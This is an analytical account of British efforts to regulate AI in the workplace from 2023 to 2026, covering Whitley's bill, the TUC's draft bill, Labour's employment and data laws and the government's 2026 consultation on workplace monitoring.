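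Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, said in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October that Britain would not rush to regulate AI, because his government preferred to encourage innovation and nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He proposed to build the state's expertise first, and announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

His argument about understanding is a good one for the most advanced models, whose abilities surprise even their developers. It is weaker for workplace software, because employers were already using CV filters and productivity scores, and cases like Amazon's had made the main faults of these tools familiar. Lawmakers can also decide who must prove discrimination without knowing what the next generation of models will be able to do.

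Parliament's session ended the same day. Prorogation, the formal end of a session, kills any unfinished private member's bill, which cannot be carried over to the next session as a government bill can. The second reading of Whitley's bill was still four weeks away. Computer Weekly's *TUC publishes legislative proposal to protect workers from AI* correctly gives the October prorogation as the reason the bill went no further.

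Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of technology laws, incorrectly dates the end of the bill to 18 May 2023, the day after Whitley introduced it. It lists the bill as "rejected" because the parliamentary session had ended, but the session continued for more than five months after that date. "Rejected" is also misleading, since MPs never voted against the bill.

### The Bletchley summit

Six days after the prorogation, Sunak's government opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The meeting on 1 and 2 November was about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The guests included US vice-president Kamala Harris, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, a Chinese vice-minister, Elon Musk, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as academics and some civil society groups. The government's published list of participating organisations included no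 trade union.

The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, through deliberate misuse or because people lost control of it, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They pledged to study the risks together and develop policies suited to their own circumstances. The declaration lists employment among the areas of daily life where AI was already used. It also says that fairness, human oversight, privacy and the reduction of bias need attention, but it makes no commitments on work.

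The first day consisted of eight roundtables. Three dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and a fourth with the effects of frontier AI on society, including election disruption, bias, crime and inequality. The other four were about what developers, governments, international bodies and scientists should do. The summary of the session on society described AI as a threat to democracy, civil rights and equality and called for clarity on how existing laws applied to it. None of the eight dealt with employment.

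More than 100 organisations and individuals had objected to this agenda in an open letter to Sunak on 30 October. The TUC organised the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, and the signatories included Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO. They complained that the summit had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also thought it focused on remote dangers from systems whose makers were helping to shape the rules. People were already losing jobs because of an algorithm's decision, they said, or being refused loans because of where they lived.

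The government had given its reasons in material published before the summit: frontier models were improving very fast, their risks crossed borders, and no existing forum was concentrating on them. Ministers accepted that discrimination and mass automation were serious problems too, but thought other international bodies and each country's own policies, in Britain's case the white paper, should deal with them.

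This was a reasonable plan for a two-day meeting. Employment law is mostly a national matter, and the United States and China would not have agreed on tribunal procedure at Bletchley. The weakness was in the government's domestic policy, since the white paper had ruled out new rights for the time being. Harris came closer to the letter's view in a speech in London on the first day. She argued that the harms AI was already causing could be existential for the people who suffered them, and gave the example of a pensioner who lost his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

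### The King's Speech and Lord Holmes's bill

The King's Speech on 7 November promised that Britain would continue to lead international discussions on AI safety. It included a bill on self-driving vehicles, and ministers had carried over their data protection bill, but it contained no general AI bill. Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, noted that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had drawn attention to the omission.

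On 22 November, two days before the second reading of Whitley's bill had been due, Lord Holmes introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the House of Lords. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them, which the government had decided against in its white paper. Haynes Boone's *Private Members’ Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords* (2023) describes this as a response to the worry that regulators lacked the time and technical knowledge to manage alone. Whitley had made much the same complaint in April.

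Holmes's bill would also have required businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to appoint an AI officer, responsible for its safe and non-discriminatory use, and to let accredited outsiders audit their systems. An auditor might have found the bias in a CV filter without an applicant having to sue. But SCL's summary, *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill has first reading in the House of Lords* (2023), mentions no duty to consult unions, no right to human review and no change to the burden of proof. Ministers would have had to set much of the detail, including any fines, through later regulations.

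Holmes shared Whitley's concern about hiring. He told Computer Weekly in March 2024 that people were already "on the wrong end of AI decisions in recruitment", often without knowing it. At his bill's second reading that month, he said it was "time to legislate and to lead" (Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024)). The bill reached its third reading in the Lords on 10 May, when Lord Leong, speaking for Labour, said there was a consensus that AI needed some kind of regulation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024). The general election then ended the session before the Commons could debate the bill. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows that Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025.

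## Labour's policy and what became of the proposals

Labour's front bench praised the TUC's proposals in the Westminster Hall debate of April 2023 but promised few of them. Justin Madders told MPs that "we cannot go far wrong" by holding to the TUC's recommendations. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript, he committed only to the New Deal for Working People, Labour's planned package of employment reforms, including its right to switch off. He also wanted unions to be "central to the introduction of any new technologies into the workplace", but did not say whether the law would require employers to involve them. He made no promise on the burden of proof or a right to human review.

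Madders said the right to switch off would guard against employers using AI to intensify work. A right to ignore messages in the evening could have done so only in part, because the closely monitored workers he had described were under pressure during working hours.

Labour developed its policy on the most powerful AI models separately. In June 2023 Lucy Powell, the shadow digital secretary, told The Guardian that companies should need a licence to build them, much as those in medicine and nuclear power do. Peter Kyle took over the technology brief that September. Before the Bletchley summit he complained that Sunak had still not explained how he would regulate such models, and in February 2024 he said Labour would require developers by law to share their safety test results with the government.

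Labour had good reason to treat frontier AI and workers' rights separately. Licensing model developers would leave open how a warehouse manager could use productivity scores, and consulting warehouse staff would not make a dangerous model safer. But this separation meant that a Labour government could regulate frontier AI without giving workers any of the rights in Whitley's bill.

The Conservatives were moving in a similar direction to Labour. On 6 February 2024 Sunak's government published its response to the consultation on its AI white paper. Ministers kept the white paper's five principles out of statute, gave regulators £10 million to build their expertise, and asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April. They accepted that developers of the most capable models might eventually need binding rules, but offered workers no new rights.

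### The TUC writes its own bill

In September 2023 the TUC launched a taskforce to draft an AI and employment bill. Personnel Today listed Whitley among the members, with the Labour MP Darren Jones, the Conservative David Davis and Chris Stephens of the Scottish National Party. The human resources institute CIPD and the industry body techUK also took part. Robin Allen and Dee Masters, the lawyers behind the TUC's earlier recommendations, wrote the text and revised it after each of three meetings. The TUC published the bill on 18 April 2024.

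The clearest evidence that Whitley's bill influenced anything is a footnote in *The AI Bill project*, the TUC's account of how its own draft bill came about. According to the footnote, Whitley's bill "also inspired" the project and was itself based on the TUC's 2021 manifesto. Most of the ideas had therefore started with the TUC and come back to it. *The AI Bill project* also states that the draft expresses the TUC's policy and not necessarily that of the organisations that advised on it, so the involvement of a Conservative MP or an industry body does not prove wider support.

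Unlike Whitley's bill, Allen and Masters's draft *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* has a full text, with thirteen parts and four schedules, though it leaves the maximum compensation for several claims blank. It settles two questions Whitley's speech had left open. A decision is high-risk if it could have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker, employee or jobseeker, and for decisions on a set list, an employer who disputes this must prove that the decision is not high-risk. The draft also covers decisions "taken or supported by" AI. The rules would therefore have applied when a manager followed a software score, which Article 22 of the UK GDPR did not ensure.

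#### Consultation and risk assessment

Whitley wanted employers to consult before introducing any AI. The draft limits the duty to high-risk decisions but sets out what an employer must do. For example, a warehouse operator that wants to use software from 1 June to decide who loses shifts must first complete a "Workplace AI Risk Assessment" covering health and safety, equality, data protection and human rights. By 1 May, it must also have shared the assessment with staff, listened to their concerns and discussed how to remove or change anything harmful. It must consult any recognised union for at least a month, under rules Allen and Masters adapted from those on collective redundancies.

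The employer would have to repeat all this at least every twelve months. Later assessments would have to record how often the software made inaccurate decisions, how often a person changed a decision, whether the software had caused harm, and how it had affected groups protected by the Equality Act. This partly provides the "continuous process" that Mary Towers wanted when she commented on Whitley's bill. A year is still a long time to wait if a supplier adds a new feature in the second month. The draft also omits the right to refuse that she had asked for.

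Whitley's plan was better for job applicants in one respect, because it would have made employers publish their equality audits. Under the draft, employers share the risk assessment only with existing staff, while applicants can consult a register that lists the systems the employer uses and shows whether an assessment exists. A woman rejected by a CV filter could find out about the filter, ask for a written explanation of the decision and have a trained person reconsider it, but she would not necessarily find out how other women had fared.

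#### The burden of proof and the audit defence

Allen and Masters, like Whitley, reverse the burden of proof. If a claimant alleges that an employer discriminated by relying on AI, the tribunal must find against the employer unless the employer shows that neither it nor the system discriminated. Allen and Masters also add a defence that Whitley had not mentioned. An employer that cannot disprove discrimination still wins if it did not create or modify the system, audited the system for discrimination at each stage of development before using it, and had safeguards in place to prevent discrimination afterwards.

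The employer whose CV filter passes twice as many men as women could not use the defence if it had built the filter itself, as Amazon did. But if it had bought the filter, audited it thoroughly and kept up the safeguards, it would defeat the rejected woman's claim even though the filter had discriminated. Under the draft, others in the supply chain might still be liable, but she would have to find the supplier and bring a different kind of claim.

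The defence addresses the complaint that a reversed burden of proof would punish small firms for their suppliers' mistakes, but it is hard to use. The employer must audit stages that include how the supplier acquired the training data and chose the model, which a café owner who subscribes to a recruitment website is unlikely to find out. The draft would let ministers exempt very small businesses from the duties or modify those duties. The defence would give larger firms a reason to buy only from suppliers who open their systems to auditors, which might prevent more discrimination than the court cases would.

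#### The right to disconnect

Whitley had promised a right to disconnect without describing how it would work. The draft would bar employers from requiring employees to monitor or answer work messages, or do any work, outside their normal hours, except in genuine emergencies. A collective or workforce agreement could set different arrangements. Dismissing someone for using the right would be automatically unfair. The right would cover only employees, so it would exclude many gig workers, whose apps may contact them at any hour.

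The TUC also published a YouGov poll of 1,451 working adults from April 2024, in which 69% thought employers should have to consult staff before introducing technologies such as AI. More respondents opposed AI making decisions about dismissal (86%) than about hiring (77%). The consultation question did not mention cost or delay, so the poll is better evidence that the idea was popular than that people would have backed the bill's details.

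### Labour's promises in government

Labour won the general election of July 2024. Whitley did not stand, having lost the selection for the redrawn Birkenhead seat to another Labour MP, Alison McGovern, in 2023. In its manifesto, Labour kept its two policies separate. It promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and also promised to carry out its Plan to Make Work Pay, the successor to the New Deal that Madders had described.

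The plan took up two of Whitley's proposals. The first was consultation. Labour promised that proposals to introduce surveillance technology would, "at a minimum", require "consultation and negotiation, with a view to agreement" with unions or, where there was no union, elected staff representatives. This was narrower than Whitley's duty to consult "meaningfully", which had covered all AI, but it demanded more of employers. Labour's version resembled the duty that the European Parliament had tried and failed to put into the EU AI Act.

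The second was the right to switch off. The plan cited Ireland and Belgium as models and referred to employers and workers agreeing policies that suited them, which was weaker than the ban on out-of-hours demands in the TUC's draft. In March 2025 newspapers reported that ministers had dropped the idea to reassure businesses. The Employment Rights Act 2025, which carried out much of the rest of the plan, does not include it.

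The Act also does not deal with AI. Peers moved amendments on AI in July 2025, but the government did not accept them. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Workplace surveillance technologies* notes that the promised measure on surveillance is "not part of" the Act either. Ministers said they still intended to introduce it. Lord Leong, by then a government whip, said in a Lords written answer in September 2025, printed by Parallel Parliament, that the government had committed to making workplace monitoring technologies subject to consultation and negotiation.

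Labour did not take up the reversed burden of proof, the tribunal claim over inaccurate data or the published equality audits. In January 2026 the government announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit to study AI's effects on jobs and advise ministers on how to respond. The unit does not give workers a way to challenge a decision.

### Automated decisions

Labour passed much the same change to human review that it had criticised in opposition. The Conservatives' data protection bill fell when Sunak called the election, and Labour replaced it with what became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Employers may now generally make significant decisions about people using software alone, with tighter limits where the decision relies on sensitive information such as health data. They must tell people about the decision and let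 them put their side, request human intervention and contest the outcome.

The duty to tell people partly answers Madders's 2023 question about how workers would know of such decisions, but a worker whose employer ignores the duty is in the same position as before. *Make Work Pay* (2026), a UK government consultation paper on monitoring at work, says that the safeguards still apply when human oversight is only token, as under Article 22, but not when a manager properly considers the software's output. Whitley's universal right to human review might have covered this second kind of decision, and the TUC's draft certainly would have.

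Labour kept the data protection impact assessments that the Conservative bill would have abolished. Employers must still carry one out for intrusive or high-risk monitoring, but they do not have to include the equality audit Whitley proposed or publish the result.

The ICO is preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. It was still gathering material for the code in the autumn of 2026, when it gave firms that make or use AI agents until 20 November to submit evidence on matters such as security, logging and who is legally responsible for the data (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A code could make the existing safeguards easier to enforce, particularly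 if it explains when a manager's involvement is meaningful, but it cannot extend them to decisions that the Act leaves out.

### Consultation on monitoring at work

On 8 July 2026, two years after the election, the government asked for views on Labour's promise on surveillance. The law firm Littler called this the first significant step towards meeting the party's commitments on surveillance and discriminatory algorithms. Ministers had replaced the word "surveillance" with "monitoring", which they considered more accurate because the technology now does more than observe people.

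The government defines the technology as tools that use information about "workers and their activities". These include simple tools that need not use AI, such as GPS tracking and keystroke logging, as well as software that scores performance or allocates shifts. But the definition seems to leave out CV filters that reject job applicants, which Whitley's bill would have covered.

The government also admits that nobody knows how common monitoring is. In a 2025 survey of managers, one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity, compared with one in five in the ICO's 2023 research. Other estimates range from 20% to 85% because researchers define monitoring differently, so the apparent rise may be partly due to differences in the questions they asked.

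#### Three options

The first option is a statutory code of practice, under which employers should explain why they are monitoring staff, involve them, check the accuracy of the data and give them a way to challenge decisions. Workers could not sue over a breach of the code alone. If a worker won another claim, such as unfair dismissal, and the tribunal found that the employer had unreasonably ignored the code, it could raise the compensation by up to 25%. Whitley's bill would have allowed a warehouse worker who lost shifts because a scanner logged her breaks wrongly to go to a tribunal, but the code would give her no new claim. The government accepts that gig workers might benefit less than employees because they can bring fewer kinds of claim.

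The second option is closest to what Labour had promised. Parliament would require employers to consult and negotiate with unions or elected representatives before introducing monitoring technology. They would have to aim for agreement but would not need to reach it, and employers would keep the final decision. Tribunals could penalise an employer that skipped the process, for example by awarding money to the staff affected, but would not normally stop it from using the technology. The government also describes a weaker version, in which employers would only have to provide information, invite comments and record how they had considered them.

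The third option is guidance with no legal force, which ministers concede may do little where employers already ignore good practice or workers have little say. They also say that doing nothing "remains a legitimate outcome" if the evidence does not show a clear problem. The government now says it has no settled preference, although Labour had made consultation and negotiation the minimum in its plan and Leong had repeated the commitment only nine months earlier.

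Ministers have a serious objection to a legal duty to consult. Existing duties mostly concern single events, such as redundancies, whereas monitoring software often arrives through trials and updates. An employer might not know when a change was large enough to require consultation, and small firms without personnel departments would find repeated consultations costly. In 2023 Towers had argued instead that these trials and updates made continuous consultation necessary. The annual review in the TUC's draft is a workable compromise, and because the draft covers only high-risk decisions, employers would not have to consult about every update.

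The TUC's reply to the consultation, also titled *Make Work Pay*, appeared on 28 September 2026. It welcomed the consultation and quoted Labour's promise in full. It also cited a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, more than 70% of whom had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. The survey is old and covers only one union's members, but workers without a union to speak for them may well have even less say.

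The consultation closed on 30 September. On 3 December the government was still considering what to do, according to *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026).

### The promised AI bill

Labour had not brought in its law on powerful models either. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, and no general AI bill followed. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October 2026 the government was presenting itself as a world leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far its own rules should go and which risks they should address.

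That month ministers proposed a new clause for their Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). The clause went further towards Labour's manifesto promise than anything the party had proposed before, although it was part of a bill about security.

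Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted to go further. In September its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the existing law "patchy and confused" and warned that some people harmed by AI would get no redress. One of its examples was software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee also thought that developers could too easily pass liability on to the organisations using their systems, and that whoever was best able to prevent the harm should be responsible for it. Whitley's bill had reversed the burden of proof and placed it on the employer, so the committee's approach would have served small firms better.

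On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told the Commons Liaison Committee that countries must agree on the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) presents this agreement as urgent. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek common safeguards through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency before introducing a dedicated AI law at home.

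Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a further reason to wait when he told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, published 7 December). Developers might keep a model out of Britain if British rules were much stricter than other countries'. But the argument has little bearing on most of Whitley's proposals, because a British employer can consult its staff, or have a manager reconsider a dismissal, whichever company made the software.
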